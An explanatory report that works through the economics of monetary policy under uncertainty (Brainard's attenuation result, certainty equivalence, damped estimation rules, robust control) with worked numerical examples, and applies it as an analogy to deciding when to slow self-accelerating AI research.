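# Cautious steps or early insurance: what monetary policy under uncertainty implies for responding to self-accelerating AI

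## The two policy problems and the terms they share

Economists who study monetary policy under uncertainty examine how a central bank should set interest rates when it knows neither where the economy is heading nor how strongly its own actions will work. In 1967 William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. But central banks later found reasons to do more, and sooner, when interest rates are already close to zero, because a bank that waits may then have no cuts left to make. Governments and AI laboratories now face a similar decision. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which may speed up progress, and governments and laboratories have to decide whether to slow it before the evidence is conclusive. No published work appears to apply Brainard's result by name to the pace of AI development, so the comparison is an analogy,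 and each part of it needs testing.

In this report, "Brainard's result" always means the result of William C. Brainard, not Lael Brainard, who also spoke about policy under uncertainty. William is an emeritus professor at Yale, according to FRASER's *Brainard, William C*. Bernanke (2007), in *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, a speech he gave as Federal Reserve chairman, praised the "elegant 1967 paper" by "Bill Brainard". Lael joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in June 2014 and was its vice chair from May 2022 to February 2023, according to FRASER's *Statements and Speeches of Lael Brainard*. In March 2019, Lael Brainard (2019), in *Navigating cautiously*, counseled "a period of watchful waiting". That June, when the Fed had little room to cut interest rates, she invoked "basic principles of risk management" in remarks excerpted in investingLive's *Comments from Brainard*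 (2019).

### How a central bank steers

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, conducts monetary policy mainly through the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, an explainer for the public, describes how the Fed moves this rate. Banks earn interest on the deposits they keep at the Fed and are unlikely to lend to one another for less, so when the Fed raises the interest it pays, the overnight rate rises too. Other short-term rates follow quickly. Mortgage rates, share prices and the value of the dollar also depend on where people expect the overnight rate to go. More expensive credit leads households and firms to spend less, which restrains prices and tends to raise unemployment. Cheaper credit does the reverse.

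Congress requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. The Fed committee that sets interest rates defines stable prices as 2 percent annual inflation. It sets no fixed target for employment, because the level an economy can sustain depends mostly on things other than monetary policy. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) keeps the federal funds rate as the committee's primary tool.

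In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point, its first rise in three years. In October it left the rate at about 3.9 percent, although inflation was still above target. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Reserve Keeps Rates Unchanged Despite Elevated Inflation* (2026) quotes the Fed as saying that holding off allows "the accumulation of more information."

Information accumulates slowly, and so do the effects of policy. The San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* puts the main effect of a rate change on output at three months to two years after the change, and the effect on inflation at perhaps one to three years, or more. By those estimates, the September 2026 rate rise would have its main effect on inflation between the autumn of 2027 and the autumn of 2029, if not later. Milton Friedman, who coined the phrase "long and variable lags," took them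 as a reason for central banks to stop fine-tuning the economy and follow a simple rule for the growth of money. Jefferson (2024), a later Fed vice chair, remarked in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* that this rule fared less well than Friedman's warning about lags.

Because of the lag, a central bank has to act on a forecast. Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, a background paper for the Fed's rate-setting committee, call policy "necessarily forward-looking" for this reason. Forecasts are not very good. Lael Brainard (2017), in *Monetary Policy in a Time of Uncertainty*, reported that over thirty years, outside forecasts of the unemployment rate one year ahead had missed by more than three quarters of a percentage point a third of the time. Forecasts of short-term interest rates had missed by more than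 one and a quarter points equally often. A bank that waited until it was sure would act a year or more too late.

### Scoring the misses

To say which action is best, economists first need a way to score outcomes. They use a loss function, a formula that turns each miss of the target into a cost. Clouse (2018), in *Short Takes on Monetary Policy Strategy*, a Fed staff primer, gives the standard version:

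L = ½(u² + π²)

Here π is inflation minus its target, and u is unemployment minus its "natural rate," the rate that prevails when the economy is at full employment. Squaring makes large misses count disproportionately more than small ones. With a 2 percent target, inflation of 4 percent misses by 2 points and is four times as bad as inflation of 3 percent, which misses by 1. Squaring also makes the direction of a miss irrelevant, so inflation of zero is exactly as bad as inflation of 4 percent. Both properties are assumptions about what matters, and a policymaker may reject either.

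When the outcome is uncertain, the policymaker picks the action with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. In practice the sum also includes discounted losses from future years, since today's interest rate affects them too.

### Why a doubtful forecast need not change the action

Under the standard assumptions, a central bank acts the same way whether its forecast is shaky or firm. A small example with made-up numbers shows why.

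Suppose inflation will run 2 points above target if the bank does nothing, and each unit of policy lowers it by exactly 1 point. A bank that knows this applies 2 units and hits the target. Now suppose the bank is unsure: the overshoot will be either 1 point or 3 points, with equal chances. The average is still 2. Leaving out unemployment and the factor of one half, which do not affect the comparison, the bank's choices look like this:

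| Units of policy | Miss if the overshoot is 1 | Miss if the overshoot is 3 | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Two units is still best. The bank is worse off than before, since it now misses by 1 whatever happens, but no other choice does better. In general, if the overshoot has average m and variance v (the average squared distance from m), then p units of policy give an expected loss of

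(m − p)² + v

The second term is the loss due to uncertainty. It does not contain p, so the bank cannot reduce it and does best by setting p equal to m. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the best action is the same as if every uncertain quantity equaled its average.

The result also holds for lopsided risks. Suppose the overshoot has a 90 percent chance of being 1 point and a 10 percent chance of being 11. The average is again 2, so the best action is again 2 units, even though the most likely overshoot is only 1. Because of the unlikely bad case, a bank that follows certainty equivalence already does twice what it would do if it planned only for the most likely overshoot. An insurance move is an early action justified by a bad outcome that is possible but not the most likely one, so ordinary averaging already includes some insurance. The harder question is when a policymaker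 should do more or less than the average implies.

Certainty equivalence requires that the loss is quadratic; that the economy responds in proportion to policy; that the uncertainty concerns only things policy cannot affect, such as next year's oil price; and that the bank can choose any setting, both now and next year. If the third condition fails because the bank is unsure how much one unit of policy achieves, every extra unit widens the range of outcomes, which is why Brainard's result calls for a smaller response. Jefferson describes the method as two steps: find the certainty-equivalent policy, then adjust it for the particular uncertainty at hand. A response is therefore cautious or forceful relative to the certainty-equivalent policy.

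### The zero lower bound

The last condition, freedom to choose any setting, fails because people can hold cash. Banknotes pay no interest but keep their face value, so a lender offered a rate well below zero would rather hold them. The zero lower bound is the point near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut its interest rate. In its documents, the Fed often calls this the "effective lower bound" because the exact floor may be slightly below zero.

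The Fed ran out of room to cut rates in 2008. Between mid-September 2007 and late December 2008 it cut its target from 5¼ percent to near zero, and the economy still needed substantial support. As substitutes for further cuts, the Fed gave public guidance that rates would stay low and, over six years, bought roughly $3.7 trillion of longer-term securities to push down longer-term rates. It did not raise its target again until December 2015. With rates at about 3.9 percent in October 2026, the Fed has less room to cut than it used in 2007 and 2008.

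### The decision about AI

The AI counterpart starts with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Some of this is already happening. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic says its Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Anthropic added that recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems designing and building their own successors with little human input, is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

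Self-acceleration is AI progress speeding up because AI contributes to AI research. If AI tools made every researcher 50% more productive and then stopped improving research, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. For that, each generation of systems has to speed up work on the next one by enough to outweigh whatever is getting harder. The share of code written by AI does not show which of these is happening, because code is only one ingredient of research, and a company can produce far more of it while still waiting on experiments, chips or good ideas.

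*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, gives reasons to expect a sharp acceleration in technology generally. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Based on trends in early 2025, the paper estimates that AI research effort will grow at least 25-fold a year, even after it equals the human total. If the two were equal at the start of a year, their sum would be about thirteen times as large at the end of it. These figures measure effort rather than progress, and the paper expects much smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's evidence shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap," but he did not rule out a speed-up: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." The strength of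 the feedback still has to be measured.

Pacing means deliberately slowing some part of the work on the most capable AI systems. A laboratory might postpone a training run or limit how much its models work on their successors, and governments might require the same of every laboratory at once. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause, so that "societal structures and alignment research" (research on making AI systems do what people intend) can keep up. Skeptics noted that the company made this call days after filing for a stock market listing, and Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance." Whatever Anthropic's motives, its wording suggests that a "miss" here could be the gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions and safety research can adapt. Nobody publishes a monthly measure of that gap, there is no agreed target for it,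 and no single committee controls the instrument.

The timing problem carries over more easily. In a purely illustrative example, AI progress continues at today's pace in one world, while in another the pace doubles every year. After three months, the second world has made only about 9 percent more progress, a difference that rough measurements could easily miss. During the second year, it makes nearly three years' worth of progress at today's pace. If a slowdown takes a year to negotiate and put in place, policymakers have to start while the two worlds still look much alike.

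Policymakers deciding whether to slow AI can err in two ways. They can slow progress that was never going to become self-accelerating, which needlessly delays medical advances and other benefits or gives a lead to rivals who did not slow. Or they can slow self-accelerating progress too late, when decisions that are hard to reverse are already arriving faster than anyone can think them through. Similarly, a central bank that suspects inflation is building can put people out of work by tightening needlessly or let inflation take hold by tightening too late. The squared loss gives errors of equal size the same weight in either direction, which is a tolerable simplification when the bank can reverse this year's mistakes next year. For AI, equal weights would assume away much of the dispute over whether slowing too late is the worse mistake.

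## Brainard's result: an uncertain policy effect calls for a smaller response

The policy effect, also called the multiplier, is the amount by which one unit of policy changes the outcome. Central banks can only estimate it from what happened after past changes in interest rates. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) worked out how uncertainty about the policy effect should change the size of the response.

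### The formula

Let g be the gap the policymaker wants to close, such as 4 points of excess inflation. Let a be the number of units of policy and b the policy effect, so that each unit narrows the gap by b points. The miss is then g − ba. A policymaker who knew b would choose a = g/b and hit the target. Brainard's policymaker knows only the average of b, written m, and its standard deviation s, which is the square root of its variance. (The earlier example used the letters m and v for the overshoot. From here on they describe the policy effect.)

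Write b as m + e, where e is the surprise in the policy effect. The surprise averages zero, and its square averages s². The squared miss is

(g − ma − ea)² = (g − ma)² − 2(g − ma)ea + e²a²

The middle term averages zero, which leaves

expected loss = (g − ma)² + s²a²

In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999), the economists Nicoletta Batini, Ben Martin and Chris Salmon call these terms bias and variance. The first is the square of the average miss, and the second measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. Increasing the policy response a reduces the bias until a reaches g/m, but raises the variance from the first unit.

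The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to a is zero:

−2m(g − ma) + 2s²a = 0

Solving for a, and writing v for the ratio s/m, gives

a = (g/m) / (1 + v²)

The numerator, g/m, is the certainty-equivalent action. The denominator is larger than 1 whenever s is above zero, so the best action is smaller than g/m. Responding less than one would if the policy effect were known is called attenuation. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, derives the same formula for an economy that also has random shocks unrelated to policy. The size of those shocks does not affect the best action, as certainty equivalence implies.

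Here are the results for a gap of 4 and an average policy effect of 1. Doing nothing costs 16 in every row.

| Standard deviation of the effect | Best action | Average gap left open | Expected loss at the best action | Expected loss at an action of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

In the last row the standard deviation is as large as the average effect, and a policymaker who acts as though the effect were exactly 1 does no better than one who does nothing. With a standard deviation of 2, an action of 4 would produce an expected loss of 64, four times the loss from doing nothing, and the best action would be 0.8.

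The size of the cut depends only on the ratio v, and because the formula squares v, modest uncertainty makes little difference. The best action is 1 percent below the certainty-equivalent one when v is 0.1 and 6 percent below when v is 0.25. The cut reaches a fifth when v is 0.5 and a half when v is 1. However large v becomes, the best action never falls to zero. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, drew the same lesson from his own analysis: "uncertainty does not imply inaction." The best action also stays proportional to the gap, so Brainard's result does not support ignoring a problem until it is large.

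### Why the policymaker aims short

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the policymaker applies 3.2 units and expects to leave 0.8 points of the gap open. To see why the policymaker aims short, suppose the policy effect is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which keeps the average at 1 and the standard deviation at 0.5.

Four units of policy leave 2 points of the gap open if policy turns out weak and overshoot by 2 points if it turns out strong. Cutting the response to 3.2 units leaves 2.4 points open in the weak case but shrinks the overshoot in the strong case to 0.8. The squared miss rises from 4 to 5.76 in the weak case and falls from 4 to 0.64 in the strong case. The smaller response is better overall because each unit withheld changes the outcome by 1.5 points when policy is strong and would otherwise overshoot, but by only half a point when it is weak.

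Bernanke (2004) explained the idea with miniature golf in *Gradualism*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor. A player leads the tournament on the final hole but has to use an unfamiliar putter. A normal stroke might send the ball well past the cup, so the player should hit more softly than usual and accept that the first putt may stop short and require a second.

Bernanke then imagined the hole on top of a plateau, where a ball hit too softly rolls back down and out of bounds. There the player should hit harder than usual, because falling short is much worse than overshooting. The squared loss excludes this case because it treats the two errors as equally bad, so the formula holds only where that is a fair approximation.

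### When the gap and the policy effect move together

The derivation also assumes that surprises in the policy effect are unrelated to the size of the problem. The Bank of England economists note that Brainard himself gave examples in which caution fails because the uncertain quantities vary together. If the gap is uncertain too, with average g, the best action becomes

a = (mg + c) / (m² + s²)

where c is the covariance of the gap and the policy effect. It is positive if policy tends to work well when the gap is large, and negative if policy tends to work badly then.

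Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the gap is 7 points and each unit of policy closes 1.5 points. In the other, the gap is 1 point and each unit closes 0.5 points. The average gap is still 4 and the average effect is still 1, but c is now 1.5 and the best action is 4.4 units, more than the 4 that certainty equivalence implies. Policy is strong only when the gap is large, so there is less danger of overshooting. If the large gap comes with the weak effect instead, c is −1.5 and the best action is 2 units, below the 3.2 in the table.

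In general, the best action is larger than the certainty-equivalent one when c is greater than s²g/m, which is 1 in this example. For AI, the best response therefore depends both on how uncertain the overall effect of slowing research is and on whether slowing it would work better or worse if self-acceleration is strong.

### Several uncertain instruments

A policymaker with one target needs only one instrument if the effects of every instrument are known. Brainard found that when those effects are uncertain, the best policy generally uses all the available instruments, even for a single target. Errors in different instruments partly cancel, much as an investor reduces risk by holding shares in more than one company.

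In the last row of the table, one instrument has an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best action is 2 units, and the expected loss is 8. If policymakers add a second instrument that is just as unreliable but whose effect varies independently of the first's, the best policy uses 1⅓ units of each. Total policy rises to 2⅔ units, yet the expected loss falls to about 5.3. Adding a less reliable instrument also helps. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second a standard deviation of 1, the best mix is about 2.7 units of the first and 0.7 of the second, and the expected loss falls from 3.2 with the first alone to about 2.7.

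This benefit depends on the errors being separate. If the two instruments always fall short together, perhaps because both rest on the same mistaken belief about how the economy works, adding the second, equally unreliable instrument leaves the loss at 8.

Williams, unlike Brainard, recommended that a central bank with several instruments rely on the one whose effect is least uncertain, and turn to others only after using that one as fully as it can. The arithmetic above gives nearly the same result when the policymaker knows the first instrument's effect almost exactly, because that instrument then closes nearly the whole gap, leaving little of it for the second.

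### A smaller response and a slower one

Attenuation means reducing the total size of a response, while gradualism means spreading a response over several small steps. A central bank could deliver a full-sized response in ten steps, or a reduced one in a single step. Discussions of Brainard's result often conflate the two, and Bernanke presented the result as a reason to adjust policy "more cautiously and in smaller steps."

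The two are related when the policymaker can act more than once. In the running example with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first step of 3.2 units leaves 0.8 points of the gap open on average. If the remaining gap doesn't change before the next decision, the same formula gives a second step of 0.64 units on average, then a third of about 0.13, and so on. The steps add up to 4, the certainty-equivalent amount. With a standard deviation of 1, the average steps are 2, 1, ½ and so on, which also add up to 4. So Brainard's result reduces the total response if the policymaker has only one chance to act, but only slows it if the policymaker can keep acting and the gap doesn't change between decisions.

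This simple sum assumes that each step has a lasting effect, that the policymaker sees the remaining gap before acting again and that the policy effect varies unpredictably from one step to the next. It may not hold if the gap grows between decisions. The Bank of England economists make the related point that whether a gradual response ends up larger in total depends on how persistent the original shock is. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the result to many periods and shows that gradual adjustment is generally best when the policy effect is uncertain. In the simplest case, the best response is partial adjustment, in which policy covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance each period.

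### Other arguments for small steps

The Fed usually moves gradually. Between June 1989 and September 1992 it cut its rate by 6.75 percentage points in 24 moves. From January 2001 to June 2003, an episode Bernanke considered fairly rapid, it cut by 5.5 points in 13 moves. The alternative, which he called "cold turkey," would be to estimate where the rate should end up and move there at once.

Brainard's result is one reason for a central bank to respond less strongly when it is uncertain about the effect of its policy. In a passage that Jefferson quotes, Alan Blinder wrote that the result was never far from his mind when he was vice chair of the Fed, and that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate." The Bank of England economists cite research by Sack on how much the effect matters in the United States. Sack calculated the best interest-rate policy as if the central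 bank knew exactly how the economy would respond, and found that this policy reacted to shocks more strongly than the Fed had over the previous couple of decades. Allowing for uncertainty about the economy's responses made the best policy somewhat milder.

Noisy data are another reason for restraint. Suppose a new indicator shows a gap of 4 points, but half its variation is measurement error. If the gap is usually near zero, the best estimate of the true gap is only 2 points, so a policymaker should respond to 2 rather than to the raw reading of 4. This is not strictly attenuation, because the certainty-equivalent policy already uses the best estimate.

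Bernanke also argued that gradualism gives the Fed more influence over long-term interest rates, such as mortgage rates, which affect spending far more than the overnight rate does. Long-term rates depend on where investors expect the overnight rate to go, so if investors have learned that one small increase usually leads to several more, even a quarter-point rise can move long-term rates noticeably.

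Some economists add that small steps protect the financial system because they give banks and borrowers time to adjust. Bernanke thought this had some merit, but noted that bond prices can still fall sharply if a small step leads investors to expect more of them. He thought the way to steady the bond market was to make policy easy to predict.

The Fed may also act less gradually than it appears to. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, argued that it responds fairly promptly and that rates move slowly because the economy changes slowly. Bernanke replied that later studies found that both a slowly changing economy and a deliberate preference for gradual moves were needed to explain the record.

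### What learning requires

Gradualism also lets policymakers learn. After a few moderate strokes, Bernanke's golfer has a better idea of how the unfamiliar putter behaves. *U.S. Interest Rates Likely to Rise Gradually, Official Says* (2004), a report on the speech, emphasized that gradual moves would let the Fed watch the effects of its actions and adjust as needed. This argument, unlike the one about long-term interest rates, does not depend on financial markets, so it could also apply to AI.

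A central bank can use what it learns from one step to decide the next only if the effects of the first appear in time. In 2001–2003 the Fed changed rates about every ten weeks on average, but a rate change has its main effect on inflation only after a year or more. The Fed could quickly see how financial markets reacted to each cut, but it had to decide on the next several cuts before it could see what the first had done to inflation.

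The policymaker must also still be able to correct course. A soft first putt is sensible because the player gets another, but on the plateau the player learns that the stroke was too soft only after the ball has gone out of bounds.

Very small steps also reveal little about the policy effect. Suppose a policymaker believes the effect is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and other influences on the outcome have a standard deviation of 1 point. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, observing the result of a one-unit step reduces the uncertainty about the policy effect only from 0.5 to about 0.45, because the other influences account for most of the variation in the outcome. A three-unit step reduces it to about 0.28. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, call this an "experimentation motive", because today's action changes what the policymaker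 will know tomorrow. A policymaker who recalculates the best policy each period without planning to learn ignores that benefit.

Policymakers would therefore learn from a mild early slowdown of AI research only if its effect were large enough to measure and appeared while they could still tighten or lift the slowdown.

### When the policy effect is only an estimate

Brainard's formula assumes the average and standard deviation of the policy effect are known. In practice a central bank has an estimate from past data and a rough idea of how far off it may be. Economists who study optimal policy often treat the estimate as exact, which is called the plug-in rule. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, October 2026) shows how badly this rule can perform.

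The plug-in action can be extreme because it divides the gap by an estimated effect that may be close to zero. With a gap of 4 and an estimated effect of 1, the action is 4 units. If the estimate is 0.1, the action is 40 units, and if it is −0.1, the action is 40 units in the opposite direction. With one target and one instrument, such extreme actions are frequent enough, and the losses from them large enough, to make the expected loss infinite whenever the true effect is not zero, even if the estimates are usually precise. With many targets the expected loss is finite, but no single upper bound on it holds for every pattern of estimation error.

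Ordinary mistakes are common too. When the true effect is as large as the typical estimation error, the plug-in rule has a 31 percent chance of doing worse on a single target than doing nothing. This happens when the estimate has the wrong sign, or when it is less than half the true effect and the policymaker therefore responds more than twice as strongly as they should.

Kitagawa and Martinalli also conclude that the plug-in rule is a poor choice. They argue that, in a large-sample approximation, a rule that shrinks the estimated response has a lower expected loss whatever the true effects are. In simulations based on U.S. monetary policy, a rule that accounted for uncertainty did better than the plug-in rule for 95.1 to 99.9 percent of the parameter values they tried. They also applied both rules to the start of 2006. If the Fed had surprised markets each quarter, both rules would have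 set interest rates well above their actual path, but the rule that accounted for uncertainty gave a smoother and more moderate path. If the Fed had announced its path in advance, that rule would still have raised rates and then partly cut them, while the plug-in path changed shape and even sign.

### Why not do nothing?

If an uncertain policy effect is a reason to do less, a very cautious policymaker might do nothing, which means leaving policy at its current setting. A rule is minimax if its worst-case expected loss is the smallest any rule can guarantee. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when there is more than one target, doing nothing is the only minimax rule, provided that very small policy effects are possible.

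When policy has two targets, any rule that responds to noisy estimates does worse than doing nothing in some cases. Suppose inflation and unemployment are both 1 point too high, and a rate rise would lower inflation by half a point but raise unemployment by half a point. The rise would increase the sum of the squared misses from 2 to 2.5. A rate cut of the same size would also give 2.5, with the two misses swapped. Doing nothing is best here, but a policymaker working from noisy estimates cannot be sure of that and will sometimes act.

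They still advise against doing nothing. Someone who judged only by the worst case would ignore even excellent evidence that a policy works, and would leave the whole gap open when acting on a precise estimate could close most of it. They recommend a damped rule instead, which replaces m and s in Brainard's formula with the estimated effect and its standard error, the typical size of the estimation error. They say Fisher first derived this rule in 1962 and Brainard made it known among economists. With a gap of 4 and a standard error of 0.5, an estimate of 1 gives 3.2 units, as in the table. An estimate of 0.1 gives about 1.5 units, compared with 40 under the plug-in rule. With this gap and standard error, the action never exceeds 4 units, whatever the estimate.

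With a single target, the damped rule is at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the true effect is. With several targets and one instrument, its expected loss is at most 10.4 percent above the minimax level. That figure comes from an extensive numerical search and assumes that estimation errors follow a bell curve. The proven limit is looser, at 16.9 percent. For two instruments, the proven limit rises to about 87 percent, so the case for accepting the extra risk is clearest when policymakers have one main instrument. The benefit of accepting that risk is that the damped rule approaches the best possible action as the evidence improves, while doing nothing stays equally far from it.

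These guarantees hold only if the estimates are right on average. If the estimates may be biased, even slightly, doing nothing becomes the only minimax rule for a single target too. An unbiased but imprecise estimate is safer for this purpose than a precise one that may be biased, because the damped rule can allow for a known amount of noise but not for an unknown bias.

### How much damping monetary policy needs

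Montiel Olea and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by considering a one-time change in the Fed's policy rate at each of 90 dates between 1980 and 2022. The targets were inflation and unemployment over the following five years. The damped response was about 71 percent of the plug-in response at every date, which corresponds to a v of about 0.65 in Brainard's single-target formula. Uncertainty about the effects of monetary policy therefore cuts the response by nearly a third, but is far too small to justify inaction on most dates.

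They then tested both rules on 10,000 simulated histories of an economy whose policy effects they knew. The damped rule had the smaller loss only 49.8 percent of the time, so damping made almost no difference in a typical case. Its advantage came from the rare cases in which the plug-in rule prescribed enormous actions. In the worst 1 percent of cases, the plug-in rule's extra loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing. On average, the damped rule's advantage equaled the benefit of avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 percentage points that lasts five years. At every date, the plug-in rule was also more likely than the damped rule to do worse than doing nothing, often twice as likely.

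The simulation leaves out the zero lower bound, so both rules were free to call for rate cuts of any size.

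## When uncertainty calls for a larger response

Brainard's result concerns uncertainty about a policy's effects, but a policymaker may also be uncertain about how the problem will develop. Inflation that is 2 points above target this year may fade by next year or climb further, depending on how closely wages and prices follow past inflation. The feedback coefficient measures how strongly a system's present state affects its next state. If the coefficient is 0.5, half of this year's gap remains next year, and if it is above 1, the gap grows on its own. Economists who study inflation call this coefficient persistence. When they treat it as the uncertain quantity, they usually find that the central bank should respond more strongly than certainty equivalence implies.

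### An uncertain feedback coefficient

A small example, again with made-up numbers, shows why. An action a narrows a gap x to exactly x − a, so the policy effect is certain and Brainard's result plays no part. Acting costs 2a², much as a rise in interest rates costs jobs. Next year, a feedback coefficient with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s multiplies whatever remains of the gap. The policymaker minimizes the cost of acting plus the squared gap in each of the two years. The square of the coefficient averages 1 + s², so

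expected loss = 2a² + (x − a)² + (1 + s²)(x − a)²

Writing K for 2 + s² turns this into 2a² + K(x − a)². The loss is smallest where 4a = 2K(x − a), which gives

a = Kx / (K + 2)

Here are the results for a gap of 4.

| Standard deviation of the feedback | K | Best action | Share of the gap closed | Expected loss at the best action | Expected loss at an action of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 16 | 16 |
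| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 53% | 16.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 60% | 19.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 75% | 24 | 32 |

The policymaker does more because a smaller gap leaves less for the uncertain feedback to magnify. Suppose the coefficient is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so that s is 1. If the policymaker leaves 2 points of the gap open, next year's gap will be either 0 or 4. Its square averages 8, twice what it would be if the coefficient were exactly 1. Leaving only 1.6 points open lowers that average to about 5.1. Each unit of policy therefore narrows the spread of outcomes, whereas in Brainard's problem it widens the spread.

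In this example, uncertainty about the feedback has the same effect as stronger feedback. A coefficient with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gives the same K as one known to be 1.41. So a policymaker who thinks the problem is equally likely to vanish or double should respond as if it were certain to grow by 41 percent.

K contains the square of s, so modest doubt has little effect. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises the action by only 6 percent, and no amount of doubt raises it above the full gap. Doubt has this effect only because acting carries a penalty. Without the penalty, the policymaker would close the whole gap whatever the value of s, leaving no gap for the feedback to magnify.

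Economists found this in the 1970s by applying control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to economic policy. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, modeled a government that adjusts its spending to keep national income near the full-employment level while trying to avoid large adjustments. Uncertainty about the feedback coefficient made the best response larger, uncertainty about the policy's effect made it smaller, and random shocks unrelated to either made no difference. Shupp's explanation for the larger response was that closing more of the gap now also makes the next period less uncertain.

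Shupp then simulated a larger model with two policy instruments and twelve periods. Uncertainty about the feedback coefficients raised the first-period use of both instruments by 8 to 11 percent, while uncertainty about the effects of both instruments cut it by about 15 percent. When only one instrument had an uncertain effect, the best policy used that instrument less and the other much more.

Söderström (2002) applied the idea to inflation in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*. In this model, next period's inflation depends on current inflation and on how far output is from its normal level, and output responds to the interest rate. When the persistence of inflation is uncertain, the central bank may do best to react more strongly to shocks, because a stronger reaction makes future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about the other coefficients, including the effect of the interest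 rate, still makes the best response milder.

Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, points out that Söderström's result holds only if the bank also cares about output. In this model, acting against inflation lowers output, so the bank tolerates some inflation for a while. A bank that cared only about inflation would follow certainty equivalence, as the policymaker in the example would if acting had no downside.

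A discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), gives a reason for a larger response that applies even when action itself carries no penalty. Its example treats persistence as a fixed number that the bank does not know and never learns, with an average and a standard deviation of 0.5. The bank plans its whole response to a single shock in advance. If persistence is low, the bank does too much but the overshoot soon disappears, whereas if persistence is high, the bank does too little and the remaining gap lasts. Because the effects of doing too little last longer, the bank should lean toward doing too much. A bank that gives less weight to the future has less reason to do so.

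After the pandemic, economists disagreed about how long high inflation would last. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) estimated a model of the euro area. They concluded that a central bank unsure how wages, profits and prices respond to shocks should have made a larger share of its rate increases at the start than a bank certain of its model. They call this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, which accepts a modest downside to guard against a long period of inflation away from target.

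### Planning for the worst model

Averaging over possibilities requires a probability for each one. Policymakers who cannot assign them can use robust control, choosing the policy that does best under the worst model within a stated range. In the example above, if the feedback coefficient could be anything from 0 to 2, the worst value is 2, which makes K equal to 5. The best action then closes 71 percent of the gap, compared with 60 percent for a policymaker who gave 0 and 2 equal odds.

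Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the best-known version of robust control in economics. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) explains that their policymaker starts from a single approximating model and considers distortions of it that the available data could not easily reveal. These include shocks that depend in any way on the state of the economy. One number limits the size of the distortions, and the policymaker picks the rule that performs best under the most damaging of them.

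*Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni, 2002) used a narrower range. Households and firms look ahead, and two coefficients are uncertain within fixed bounds: how strongly spending responds to interest rates and how strongly prices respond to demand. The central bank could cancel every shock by moving its rate far enough, but it dislikes volatile rates, so it offsets only part of each shock. This dislike plays the same role as the cost of acting in the earlier example. A bank that plans for the worst prepares for shocks that hit inflation and output especially hard, so it accepts more volatile rates to offset more of each shock. The robust rule generally responds more strongly to inflation and output. Giannoni's follow-up, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, found that a stronger response is also likely when the behavior of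 the shocks is uncertain.

Worst-case planning does not always favor a stronger response, as Brainard's problem with a gap of 4 shows. If the policy effect could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the action with the smallest worst-case miss is 4 units, which misses by 2 points at either end of the range. That is the certainty-equivalent action, so there is no attenuation. But if the range runs from −0.5 to 2.5, which has the same midpoint, any action could widen the gap, and the best worst-case choice is to do nothing.

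*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2000) applied robust control to an estimated two-equation model of the American economy. The robust policies were more aggressive than the ordinary ones "in most (but not all) cases." Here too, the policies depended strongly on how the researchers described the uncertainty.

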